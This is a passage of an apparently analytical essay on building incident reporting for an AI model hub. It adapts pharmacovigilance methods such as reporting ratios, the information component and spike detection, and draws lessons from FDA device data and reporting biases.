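The figure for the AI Incident Database comes from a quarterly roundup by Atherton (2026), and the figure for the monitor comes from the OECD's site. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, a 2025 review, found that such databases lack version numbers. An entry may mention a version in its text, but this is too unreliable for sorting thousands of entries. An entry that contains only the description "a chatbot based on Qwen" could refer to any of more than a hundred thousand variants.

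The three totals measure different things. The OECD's figure includes hazards as well as incidents. AIAAIC covers controversies more broadly, and one entry is about smog that came from the gas turbines powering an xAI data center, not from any model's output.

The counts also depend on how each database works. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the OECD monitor processes news articles in four-day windows, so an incident whose coverage is spread over months or years can become several entries. The AI Incident Database's editors research old cases as well as new ones. Atherton describes a group of reports from Kosovo among the 148 entries added between May and July 2026, and warns that some entries come from working through older coverage. An analyst who read the dates of entry as dates of harm could mistake an editor's work on old cases for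 a rise in new incidents. As of early 2025, seven submitters had contributed more than 70% of the database's incidents, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025).

These are reasonable ways to build an archive of public events, which is what the AI Incident Database aims to be. But a user who gets a dangerous answer from a compressed model on a laptop will rarely make the news. The OECD acknowledges in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that news stories probably cover only some of the world's incidents. It is developing a way for people to submit reports directly.

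Developers who run models on their own servers can fill some of this gap from internal records, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, although outsiders usually cannot see those records. When people download a model, even its developer has no record of what they do with it. A hub would therefore depend more on user reports than a company such as OpenAI does.

The archives could still help a hub choose its event terms. For example, the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. Themes like these could form the top level of a hub's dictionary, with the lower levels drawn from real reports.

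The hub's database should store reports and cases separately. If 300 people report the same screenshot, it should hold 300 reports linked to one case, and analysts should normally count the case. Besides recording moves between families, the hub should save and date every change to an event code, so that analysts can reconstruct what anyone could have known at the time. The hub would have to build this database even if it adopted FLARE-AI, which lets people download a report or send it to several organizations but does not keep a central copy.

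### Who must report, who may report and who can see the data

A good form is of little use if people have reasons not to fill it in. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) reviews 21 studies of US reporting systems in health, transport and digital security, and compares the designs of 11 systems. It recommends a mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting for AI.

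Mandatory reporting would start with a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches. It would apply to the main AI developers, because they know the most about their systems. Everyone else could voluntarily report a wider range of problems. Gailmard and colleagues argue that a broad duty to report would bury serious cases under trivial ones and encourage companies to do the minimum. They cite the FDA's Sentinel program, which began with a narrow set of events and expanded later. They would review the list regularly, as California has done with its data breach law, which it amended to cover biometric data.

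A narrow list has to be written before the harms occur, so it can't include those that nobody expects. Much of the value of drug reporting comes from revealing such harms, and on a hub they would have to be reported through the voluntary channel. Gailmard and colleagues concede that focusing on severe events could also divert resources towards speculative harms and away from existing ones such as bias.

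The proposal also assumes that developers can report harms, but many uploaders on a hub would learn about a harm only if a user told them. Any mandatory reporting would make more sense for the hub itself, large developers, and companies that run hub models for customers. Whether anyone could be made to report is a legal question, but a hub can require some reporting as a condition of using its services.

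People who report voluntarily need protection. A company may fear a lawsuit if it admits that its model caused harm, and a researcher may have broken a model's terms of use to find a flaw. Gailmard and colleagues propose legal protection for those who report promptly and honestly, unless they were willfully negligent. Their best precedent is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. Pilots who report their own mistakes get some immunity from penalties such as license suspension, and NASA removes identifying details before releasing reports.

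A hub can promise not to close the account of someone who reports a fault in their own model, and not to pass on a reporter's name without a legal order, but it cannot grant immunity from a lawsuit. The promise should not cover people who upload models made for abuse, or they could protect themselves by reporting their own uploads. Anonymous reporting would bring in people who are afraid to give a name, but the hub could not ask them questions later. Only three of the 12 forms in Longpre and colleagues' survey allow anonymous reports. A confidential contact address is probably a better default, with anonymity as an option.

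All 11 systems that Gailmard and colleagues compared give the public some access to data, though in some cases only to summaries or anonymized reports. Public access lets outside researchers check the regulator's conclusions and look for patterns it missed. A hub could publish the model version, event terms, date and type of reporter for each case. It should withhold some inputs, because a prompt that reliably makes a model explain how to build a weapon is itself dangerous. Vetted researchers could see the full reports, and so could the model's developer, unless the developer is the suspected abuser.

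Gailmard and colleagues would route reports through existing regulators where possible, so a medical device failure would be reported to the FDA. This would avoid duplicate systems, but a hub would learn of the failure only if the FDA's report identified the hub model inside the device. The evidence for the whole proposal comes from other industries. The only AI-specific system among the 11, the AI Incident Database, is voluntary and offers no formal legal protection.

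### What happened with AI medical devices

The closest thing to a working test is MAUDE, the FDA's database of problems with medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could cause them if they recurred. Patients and doctors may also report. This mix of required and voluntary reporting resembles the design that Gailmard and colleagues recommend, and MAUDE already covers hundreds of devices that contain AI.

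Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. They state that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. That is inconsistent with their table, in which the four types of device with the most reports account for only 776 of the 943, or 82%. The reports are still concentrated, since two types, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 63% of them.

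Most of the other devices probably had no reports. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found 489 reports in total, covering only 36 of 691 AI devices. That is about half as many reports as Babic and colleagues found, even though Lin and colleagues searched the database later and should have found more per device. The two sets of devices only partly overlapped, but much of the gap probably comes from how each group matched reports to devices. Matching would be even harder on a hub, where products have no official clearance number.

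The place where the event happened was missing from all 943 reports, the date from 32% and the reporter's occupation from 30%. Whether the reporter was a health professional was missing from 73% according to the paper's text, or 65% according to its counts. All four details were missing more often than in reports on medical devices in general. Manufacturers often tried to find out more, but some users did not reply or refused to help.

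Even completed fields could mislead. Both reports coded as deaths came from calls to the company by spouses of glucose monitor users, and nothing indicated that the monitor was involved. A report coded as an injury described a false negative on a patient's heart scan, which the company traced to a human analyst's mistake. A single "event type" field had to record both what happened to the patient and what the device did. This supports separate codes for behavior and consequence, and a third field for the investigator's judgment of the cause.

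A report of a single event cannot capture some faults. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates a patient's chance of disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be working properly. But if it gives 80% for each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, something is wrong. Likewise, one rejected job application cannot show that a model for screening CVs is biased. A hub would have to test models for such faults.

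The most relevant finding for a hub is that a legal duty to report did not produce complete reports. A hub that relies on volunteers should expect even more gaps in any detail that a person has to type in. The finding applies less to version numbers and settings, which software could record automatically. The devices with the most reports are also not necessarily the most dangerous. Babic and colleagues suggest that the makers of those devices may be more conscientious, and there are no figures for how often people used each device.

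Ren and colleagues examined whether such warnings are associated with recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects a product or removes it from the market. They followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024, using MAUDE and a collection of safety notices from 18 European countries. Manufacturers issue these notices to tell customers about a problem and the manufacturer's response to it.

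| Where a warning appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither source | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

A device with warnings in both sources was about 19 times as likely to have had a recall as one with no warnings. Only 16 devices had warnings in both sources, so their true recall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 75%. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern using MAUDE alone. In their data, 14 of the 36 devices with reports had recalls, compared with 26 of the 655 without reports.

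These figures do not show that reports predict recalls, because Ren and colleagues counted any warning up to the end of the study, including those that came after a recall. Publicity about a recall may prompt reports. A safety notice in Europe and a recall in the United States can also announce the same decision by the same manufacturer. A test of whether reports give early warning would have to count only those that arrived before each recall.

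The bottom row of the table is at least as important for a hub. Of the 43 devices manufacturers recalled, 22 had no warning in either source, so a regulator who investigated only devices with warnings would have missed just over half of the recalled devices. A hub, which has far more products, should not treat a lack of reports as a sign that a variant is safe. It could still prioritize a variant when two independent sources point to the same problem, such as user complaints and a test the hub ran before seeing them.

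## Calculating which harms are reported unusually often

Disproportionality analysis needs to know only which model and which harm each report concerns. Suppose a hub's database holds 20,000 reports, each about one model and one harm. Of these, 800 (4%) are about harm E, such as a model writing malicious software. Model family F has 60 reports, and 12 of them are about E. To judge whether 12 is unusually high, an analyst first sorts all 20,000 reports into four groups, based on whether each report is about F and whether it is about E.

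| | Harm E | Any other harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family F | 12 (*a*) | 48 (*b*) | 60 |
| All other models | 788 (*c*) | 19,152 (*d*) | 19,940 |
| Total | 800 | 19,200 | 20,000 |

### Two simple ratios

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides E's share of F's reports by its share of everyone else's:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = (12 / 60) / (788 / 19,940) = 5.1

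The reporting odds ratio (ROR) does the same with odds, meaning reports of E divided by reports of anything else:

ROR = (*a* / *b*) / (*c* / *d*) = (12 / 48) / (788 / 19,152) = 6.1

The ROR is always further from 1 than the PRR, but the two are close when the harm makes up a small share of the product's reports. Both ratios correct for popular products getting more reports of every kind. If F had ten times as many reports of every kind, and the other models' reports stayed the same, its PRR would still be 5.1. Neither ratio measures risk, so F is not necessarily five or six times as dangerous as other models.

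Analysts calculate a 95% confidence interval around each ratio to allow for chance. For the PRR, the limits are

exp[ln PRR ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* − 1/(*a* + *b*) + 1/*c* − 1/(*c* + *d*))]

which gives 3.0 to 8.4 for Family F. The ROR has the simpler expression √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*) under the same formula, and its interval is 3.2 to 11.5.

According to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, the usual rule is to flag a product-harm pair if the lower limit is above 1 and there are at least three reports, or five in stricter versions. An older rule requires a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the four counts are from the counts expected if product and harm were unrelated. For F it is 36, so F meets every rule.

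These ratios are unreliable when there are very few reports. Suppose one variant has three reports in total, two of them of E. Its PRR is (2 / 3) / (798 / 19,997), or 16.7, more than three times the figure for the whole family. The confidence interval, 7.5 to 37, doesn't help. Its upper limit is impossible, because the PRR would be only 25 if every report about the variant were of E. The formula is an approximation that needs larger counts, and Tan and colleagues point out that both ratios have this weakness. This variant stays off the list only because a minimum of three reports of E is required.

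Results like this one are bound to occur by chance. If a hub had 1,000 variants with three reports each, and none was worse than average, about five would still have two or more reports of E.

### Shrinking estimates that rest on few reports

Shrinkage deals with this problem by pulling estimates based on few reports towards "no association". The information component (IC), which the WHO's monitoring center in Uppsala developed, does so in a particularly simple way. It starts with the number of reports one would expect if the product and the harm were unrelated:

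expected = (reports about F × reports of E) / all reports = (60 × 800) / 20,000 = 2.4

It then adds half a report to both the observed and the expected count, and takes the logarithm to base 2:

IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)] = log₂(12.5 / 2.9) = 2.1

An IC of 0 means as many reports as expected, and each additional unit doubles the adjusted ratio. The extra half-reports lower F's ratio only from 5.0 to 4.3. For the variant, the expected count is only 0.12, so the ratio falls from 16.7 to 4.0 and the IC is 2.0. Tan and colleagues give a more extreme example, where a single report against an expected 0.01 gives a raw ratio of 100, and the same adjustment cuts it to 2.9.

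The family and the variant now have almost the same IC, but the evidence for the two is very different. This shows up in the lower limit of the 95% interval. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, an analysis of diabetes drugs in the FDA's database, uses this approximation:

lower limit = IC − 3.3 / √(observed + 0.5) − 2 / (observed + 0.5)^1.5

The lower limit is 1.1 for Family F and −0.6 for the variant, so only Family F meets the usual threshold of a lower limit above 0. The more exact method in R Documentation's *Information component*, the manual page for a program that calculates the IC, gives 1.2 and −0.6.

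Under this method, two reports of a harm are never enough to count as unusually frequent, however few are expected. Three can be enough, although the manual page gives the minimum as more than three, which doesn't match its formula. In the invented database, a variant with three reports of E out of eight in total would just pass the threshold.

The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) bases the amount of shrinkage on the database instead of adding an arbitrary half a report. Its method, the gamma-Poisson shrinker, assumes that the true ratios of observed to expected reports fall into two groups, a large one close to 1 and a small one with higher values. It estimates the size and spread of both groups from all the counts in the database, then uses each pair's own count to work out which ratios are plausible for that pair. The EBGM is the geometric mean of those plausible ratios. Analysts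 usually flag a pair if its EB05, the value that the true ratio has a 95% chance of exceeding, is at least 2.

Suppose the method estimates that 90% of pairs belong to a group that averages 1 and 10% to a group that averages 5. (The figures below assume gamma distributions with shapes 10 and 1 and rates 10 and 0.2, respectively.) The EBGM for Family F is 4.7, close to its raw ratio, while the variant's EBGM is 3.5, well below its raw ratio of 16.7.

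| Measure | Usual threshold | Family F (12 of 60) | Variant (2 of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | Lower limit above 1, at least 3 reports | 5.1, lower limit 3.0: flagged | 16.7, lower limit 7.5: too few reports |
| ROR | Lower limit above 1, at least 3 reports | 6.1, lower limit 3.2: flagged | 48, lower limit 4.4: too few reports |
| IC | Lower limit above 0 | 2.1, lower limit 1.1: flagged | 2.0, lower limit −0.6: not flagged |
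| EBGM | EB05 of at least 2 | 4.7, EB05 2.6: flagged | 3.5, EB05 0.8: not flagged |

The EBGM needs a large database to estimate its two groups, and Tan and colleagues warn that it performs poorly with pairs that can't occur. A tablet, for example, can't cause a reaction at an injection site. A hub's database would contain many impossible pairs, such as a text-only model and a fake photograph. The IC is probably the better choice for a new hub system with few reports, because it requires no fitting and anyone can check the calculation by hand.

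### Pooling reports about a family

Shrinkage prevents false alarms about variants with few reports, but it doesn't help detect the dangerous ones among them. If the variant with two reports of E is dangerous, its IC will stay below the threshold until more reports arrive, and for most variants they never will. Pooling reports across variants is the obvious remedy. Suppose F's 60 reports concern 20 variants with three reports each, and no variant has more than two reports of E. No variant can reach the threshold alone, but the IC for the pooled reports is well above it.

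The same totals could also arise if one variant had 20 reports, eight of them of E, and the rest of the family had 40 reports, four of them of E. That variant alone has an IC lower limit of 1.5. The rest of the family has a lower limit of −0.7, so there is no clear excess without that variant, and the variant's modification is a more likely cause than the base model. Whenever a family passes the threshold, the analyst should therefore repeat the calculation, leaving out each of the most reported members in turn.

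Tan and colleagues describe a more formal test that drug analysts use for classes of related drugs, called the extended likelihood ratio test. For each drug in the class and each harm, the test calculates how much better the counts fit an excess of reports than no excess, and keeps the largest value. It then generates many simulated databases in which harms occur at random in their overall proportions, and records the largest value in each. If the value from the real data exceeds 95% of the simulated ones, at least one drug in the class probably has unusually many reports of some harm.

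This test's advantage over the PRR and ROR is that it adjusts for the number of comparisons. It would suit a family with a few heavily reported variants. It would do little for the family of 20 variants with three reports each, because it checks whether any single variant stands out and doesn't add the variants' reports together.

### Choosing the comparator

The comparator is the set of other reports that an analyst compares a product's reports with. All the calculations for F so far have used the reports on every other model on the hub. Suppose F is a family of coding models, and the other coding models have 1,940 reports, of which 291 are reports of E.

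| Comparison | Share of reports that are of E | PRR (95% interval) | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family F with all other models | 20% and 4% | 5.1 (3.0 to 8.4) | Do people report E unusually often for F? |
| Family F with other coding models | 20% and 15% | 1.3 (0.8 to 2.2) | Is F worse than models that do the same job? |
| The variant with 20 reports with the rest of F | 40% and 10% | 4.0 (1.4 to 11.7) | Did this modification change something? |

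The first two rows use the same 12 reports but lead to opposite conclusions. If E is writing malicious software, the second comparison seems fairer, because a model that people use for poetry has few chances to write any. But the second comparison would hide a problem if coding models in general were too willing to help criminals.

Drug analysts face the same difficulty. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses* describes a cancer drug that damages the heart. The signal may be clear when the drug is compared with all other drugs, but it could disappear when the comparison is limited to other cancer drugs, many of which also damage the heart. The review recommends comparing a drug with the whole database first, then with narrower groups in a second step planned in advance.

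A hub should follow this advice for most harms, but not for those that only some models can produce. Suppose a tenth of all reports concern image models, and 30% of those are about fake sexual pictures. The harm then makes up 3% of reports across the whole database, and nearly every image model would have a PRR of about 10, even if it was no worse than the others. For such harms, the comparator should include only models that can produce the same kind of output.

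The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) provides some support for dividing up the database. It reports that separate analyses of subgroups, such as age groups or regions, found more true side effects with fewer false alarms than a single analysis of a large international database. Separate analyses also did better than stratification, which combines the subgroup results into one adjusted figure. According to the guideline, small databases may not benefit, since the counts in each subgroup become too low. A new hub system would probably have enough reports to analyse text, image and audio models separately, but not to divide them much further.

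Comparing a variant with the rest of its family is the most useful of the three comparisons for finding what a modification changed. It can't detect a fault that the whole family shares, because the PRR would be about 1. It also requires a small change to the IC. The standard expected count includes the product's own reports, which makes no practical difference in a database of 20,000 reports. But in Family F, the variant with 20 reports accounts for a third of the total, so its ratio of observed to expected reports could never exceed 3. Calculating the expected count from only the other members lowers it from 4 to 2 and raises the lower limit of the IC from −0.3 to 0.6.

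Even a well-chosen comparator can mislead if one product in it has a very large number of reports of the same harm, a problem known as masking.

### Borrowing from similar harms and related models

Bayesian borrowing estimates the signal for one item partly from evidence about similar items, giving more weight to the most similar. It is a compromise between pooling, which assumes that all members of a group are alike, and separate analysis, which assumes that they have nothing in common. *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* (Haguinet, Painter and colleagues, 2025) applies it to event terms. Mouth ulcers and aphthous ulcers have separate preferred terms in MedDRA, so standard methods ignore reports of one when calculating a signal for the other.

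The team, most of whom worked at the drug company GSK, gave each pair of terms a similarity score between 0 (unrelated) and 1 (synonyms), based on where the terms sit in medical dictionaries. To estimate a drug's IC for a particular harm, they first averaged its ICs for all harms with a similarity above 0.3. In the simplest version of the method, the weight of each harm in this average is

weight = similarity / variance of the IC

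so close relatives with plenty of reports count most. The average serves as a starting estimate, and reports of the harm itself then revise it. As a safeguard, the team mixed the starting estimate with a vague one centered on "no association". If the reports of the harm conflict with those of its relatives, the vague estimate gains weight and the borrowing has less effect.

Haguinet and colleagues tested the method on FDA reports from 2015 to 2019 for 69 drugs that the agency approved in 2015 and 2016. They counted a detection as correct if it came before the FDA added the side effect to the drug's label. Borrowing raised the share of side effects detected from 50.1% to 57.0% and led to detection about five months earlier on average. The share of flags that were correct fell from 16.1% to 14.5%. These figures imply that borrowing produced about 12 additional flags for each additional side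 effect detected, compared with about six flags per side effect detected by the ordinary IC.

That improvement came with a fairly large increase in false alarms, and simply lowering the IC's threshold might achieve some of it. By Youden's index, which combines the detection rate with the false alarm rate, the two methods were almost equal over the whole period (0.246 with borrowing and 0.250 without). Borrowing did better in roughly the first two years, when the drugs were new and reports were scarce, as they always are for most models on a hub.

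The study also suggests caution with broad categories, because borrowing equally from all terms in the same MedDRA high-level group worked less well than borrowing by similarity. For example, meningitis is grouped with infections such as pneumonia and the common cold, which diluted its signal. The similarity method relied mainly on bacterial and aseptic meningitis. For mouth ulcers, this method gave a signal two and a half years earlier than the ordinary IC, partly by using a term from a different branch of MedDRA.

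The same idea could extend from similar harms to related models. This is only a proposal, and nobody appears to have tested it. In one simple form, each report about a relative would count as a fraction δ of a report:

IC = log₂[(observed + δ × relatives' observed + 0.5) / (expected + δ × relatives' expected + 0.5)]

In Family F, the variant with three reports has two of E. The other 57 reports in the family include ten of E, against an expected 2.28. With δ = 0, no reports are borrowed from the rest of the family, and the lower limit of the variant's IC is −0.6. With δ = 1, the lower limit is 1.1, the same as for the pooled family. With δ = 0.2, it is 0.3, so even modest borrowing is enough to flag the variant.

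Choosing δ would be the hard part. The distance between two models' weights is easy to calculate but could be a poor guide, since a small change in the weights can remove a model's refusals. A better method would be to give both models the same prompts and base δ on how often they behave alike. A compressed copy might then borrow almost fully from its base model, while a version without refusals might borrow very little.

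Borrowing can also flag a variant solely because of reports about its relatives. Suppose a variant has three reports, none of them of E, and all 12 of the family's reports of E concern other members. With δ = 0.5, the variant's lower limit would be 0.5, and it would be flagged. That may be a good reason to test the variant, but restricting it on this basis would be unfair. A hub that used borrowing should also show its analysts the result without it.

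### Choosing thresholds

The best evidence suggests that a hub's choice among these measures does not matter a great deal. In *Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases*, Candore, Juhlin and colleagues (2015) tested 15 algorithms, which combined five disproportionality measures with various thresholds. They used seven databases, four from drug companies, one national and two international. They calculated signals month by month for 220 products and compared them with a list of known side effects.

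No algorithm was best at both finding side effects and avoiding false alarms. Changing the thresholds greatly affected performance, but changing the measure made little difference to the best achievable performance. Candore (2016) added in a presentation for the EMA, *Screening for adverse reactions in EudraVigilance*, that an analyst could approximate all the other methods by choosing suitable thresholds for the ROR. The agency therefore chose the ROR for being easy to run and explain.

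Known side effects may be easier to detect than unknown ones, because doctors who have read about a side effect are more likely to report it. This would inflate the detection rates of all the methods but is less likely to change their ranking.

Candore also gives results for EudraVigilance alone. Sensitivity is the share of known side effects that a rule flags, and positive predictive value is the share of its flags that are correct.

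| Rule | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| ROR lower limit above 1, at least 3 reports | 40.6% | 11.0% |
| ROR lower limit above 1, at least 5 reports | 35.6% | 15.3% |
| Harm is on a fixed list of serious reactions that medicines often cause | 19.1% | 15.4% |
| Harm is medically important and a patient died | 40.9% | 5.4% |

For every 100 known side effects, the three-report rule would produce about 369 flags and detect 41 of the side effects, while the five-report rule would produce about 233 flags and detect 36. With the five-report rule, analysts would have 37% fewer flags to check but would miss about one in eight of the side effects that the three-report rule detects.

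The European Medicines Agency recommends reducing false alarms by requiring more reports rather than a lower limit well above 1. It reasons that a medicine can cause a side effect without multiplying the risk many times over, and that requiring a high ratio would permanently exclude such cases. Requiring more reports usually only delays their detection.

That argument is weaker for a hub, where many variants will never have five reports of any one harm. The EMA requires at least three reports for medicines under additional monitoring, which are mostly new, and five for others. A hub could similarly require three reports for a variant and five for a family. It should start with provisional thresholds and measure how they perform, since Candore and colleagues found that the same algorithm performed differently in different databases. To measure this, the hub would need a list of confirmed faults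 in particular models, which does not yet exist.

The fixed list in the third row of the table uses no statistics. EMA staff review any report of a reaction on the list, such as certain kinds of liver failure, even if that reaction is not reported unusually often. Among the pairs that the five-report rule did not flag, the list picked out 15.9% of known side effects, with a positive predictive value of 14.2%. A hub could draw up its own list of harms to review whenever one is reported.

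The European Medicines Agency (EMA) compared its combination of statistical and clinical rules with its previous method. The combination flagged 74,707 pairs instead of 134,396, and seven signals passed the next check instead of three. The drop in flagged pairs saves a lot of work, but there were too few signals for the increase to mean much. The EMA's *Signal management* page still refers companies to its guidance on these methods.

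Machine learning may do better than any choice of thresholds. *Comparative Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Methods*, a review by Duru, Ezeja and colleagues presented at a conference in May 2026, found 12 studies that compared machine learning with disproportionality analysis on drug reports. Machine learning performed better in nine of them. In one study, gradient boosting detected four of five side effects within a year, while the traditional methods detected none. The studies differ so much that their results are hard to combine, and one used simulated data. More importantly for a hub, these programs usually learn from examples of confirmed side effects, which drug regulators have collected for decades. Until a hub has confirmed examples of its own, starting with the IC is more realistic.

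### Detecting sudden increases

Disproportionality analysis normally uses every report ever filed about a product, so it is slow to detect changes. Suppose a model has 1,000 reports, 50 of them of a particular harm. Its owner then uploads a faulty new version, and 50 more reports arrive the next month, 10 of them of that harm. The harm makes up 20% of the new reports, but its share of all reports rises only from 5.0% to 5.7%.

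*An algorithm to detect unexpected increases in frequency of reports* (Pinheiro, Candore and colleagues, 2017) describes a test for such increases in EudraVigilance. For each pair of a medicine and a harm, a program uses the monthly report counts from the previous six months to forecast the next month's count. It flags the pair if the actual count is above the forecast's upper limit and also reaches a minimum of three or five reports. If at least four of the six months had no reports, a forecast would be unreliable, so the program applies only the minimum.

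The team tried the program on 13 past safety problems of the kind that tend to appear suddenly.

| Type of problem | Detected |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing defects | 5 of 5 |
| Medication errors | 1 of 5 |
| Abuse or misuse | 2 of 3 |
| Total | 8 of 13 |

The program detected five defects, including the contaminated heparin of 2008, using only reports of harm to patients and none that mentioned a faulty product. This matters for a hub because users who get a bad answer from a model will rarely know that its owner recently replaced the file.

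The drawback is the number of false alarms. At best, 1.29% of the flags related to the known problem. Some of the others may have been real problems that nobody had recorded, but most were probably due to chance or changes in how many people took the medicine. Download counts on a hub can rise far more abruptly than prescriptions, so a test that relies on raw counts would probably do even worse there. Splitting the reports by commercial product reduced the share of correct flags further, although it might seem a good way to locate a manufacturing defect. For two of the five defects, too few reports named the product for the team to do the calculation.

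A hub would often not need such forecasts, because it records exactly when an owner changes a file. If the reports include the file version, an analyst can put the new version in the top row of the two-by-two table and the old one in the bottom row. For example, if a harm accounts for four of 100 reports about the old version and nine of 50 about the new one, the PRR is 4.5, with an interval from 1.5 to 14. Because the PRR compares shares of reports, a surge in downloads alone would not trigger a signal. Forecasts would still be useful for changes that leave no trace on the hub, such as a new way of tricking an old model into giving dangerous answers.

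## Biases in who reports what

If malicious software makes up a large share of the reports about a model, the model may write it unusually often, or its users may be unusually willing to report it. The counts look the same in both cases. Drug safety researchers have often had this problem. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) gives measured examples from 39.9 million reports in VigiBase, comparing the observed and expected counts for each drug and harm.

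### Harms that nobody reports

People report only 5% to 10% of drug reactions, according to a 2006 estimate cited in *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*. Even life-threatening reactions often go unreported. Over six years, Canada had 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which large areas of skin detach, but its national program received reports of only 4% of them. At one Australian center, by contrast, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. The Canadian and Australian figures both appear in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

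If people reported 5% of every harm from every model, the PRR would be about the same as if they reported everything. Uneven reporting distorts it. Suppose E makes up 4% of the harms from Family F and 4% of those from other models, but F's users report E five times as readily as they report anything else. E then makes up 17% of F's reports, and F has a PRR of 4.3 without being any worse than other models.

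Under-reporting would almost certainly be worse and more uneven on a hub than it is for drugs. Doctors write many of the most informative drug reports, and a hub has no equivalent profession. A bigger problem is that users who want a harmful output will rarely report it. Suppose a chat model gives dangerous instructions to 1,000 people who did not want them, and 5% complain, so the hub receives 50 reports. If a variant without refusals gives the same instructions to 20,000 people who asked for them, and one in 10,000 complains, the hub receives only two. The earlier DeepSeek example was optimistic in this respect, since its uploads without refusals had 20 times as many reports of malicious software per download.

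A report button would bring in more reports, but mostly from people who disliked what they got, so it could make the imbalance worse. Statistical adjustment can't recover reports of harms that users had no reason to report, so for those harms a hub would have to rely on its own tests and on outsiders such as victims and security companies.

### Publicity and a product's age

Up to 1998, VigiBase held one report of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. In 1999 the figure was 42, against an expected 0.4. Fusaroli and colleagues attribute the jump to enormous publicity around a fraudulent study, since retracted, that claimed a link. Autism also became disproportionately common in reports about other vaccines. Researchers call the effect of publicity on reporting notoriety bias, and its spread to similar products the ripple effect.

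According to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, recent studies have found that notoriety matters less for signal detection than previously thought. It would probably matter more on a model hub, because thousands of people can try a famous trick on a model the evening they hear about it and report the result, while hardly anyone takes a drug to test a rumor. Variants also usually carry the base model's name, so bad publicity about one could easily affect reporting on the whole family.

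The usual correction is to calculate the ratio for each month and compare it with the dates of news stories, official warnings and lawsuits. A rise that begins just after a story suggests that publicity caused it, but does not show that the story was wrong, because journalists also write about real faults. Most variants have few reports, and dividing them by month leaves even fewer for each calculation.

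Reporting also changes with a product's age. The Weber effect is a peak in reports soon after a drug goes on sale, followed by a decline. *Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems* describes a rise over the first two years, while *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses* puts the peak in the first 18 months and notes that the pattern may not apply to all drugs. An analyst therefore can't assume that a fall in reports is due only to the product's age.

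A hub might have a faster version of the Weber effect, though nobody appears to have measured it. Enthusiasts try a new model in its first few days and discuss its faults in public, whereas many of the most downloaded models are years old and run in automated systems that nobody watches closely. A change in the kind of report would affect the PRR, although a general rise in reports would cancel out. Analysts could compare models at the same age, for example in their first 90 days, but they would have fewer reports and would miss problems that appear late.

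Changes to the reporting system can look like changes in the products. Reports to EudraVigilance increased after new European rules took effect in 2012, and *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* notes that the increase came mainly from non-serious reports by patients and other members of the public. If one popular program for running compressed models added a report button, compressed models would receive many more minor complaints than other variants. The hub should record how each report arrived, so that analysts can limit comparisons to reports from the same channel.

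### Duplicates and coding errors

A single report of E entered in the database three times is enough to meet the three-report minimum for a variant. Duplicates are common in drug databases. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, looked for drugs that cause bone death outside the jaw. They began with 24.8 million rows of FDA data and removed 4.1 million that shared a case number with another row. But one case can arrive through several channels and get several case numbers. The team matched 12,392 records that showed how soon the harm followed the drug, using drug, dates, sex and country, and found another 1,215 likely duplicates, about 10%.

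Duplicates would probably be a bigger problem on a hub, where many people may report the same screenshot. A program could look for matching files, inputs, settings and outputs, but it might merge reports that should stay separate. Two strangers who use the same well-known prompt with the same settings may get the same text, and their reports are then independent evidence that the fault affects more than one person. The hub should be able to undo any merge, and should count the people affected separately from the distinct outputs.

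Coding errors can produce far larger distortions. Doctors prescribe lanadelumab only for hereditary angioedema, a genetic disorder that causes swelling. VigiBase has 1,707 reports of the disorder with the drug, compared with an expected 0.6, probably because many reporters or coders entered the reason for treatment as a side effect. Anyone with medical knowledge would spot this error immediately, but a purely statistical check might not. Similarly, if a security researcher used a hub's model to study malicious software, a coder could record that purpose as the harm. The report form's separate field for the user's purpose should prevent some of these mistakes.

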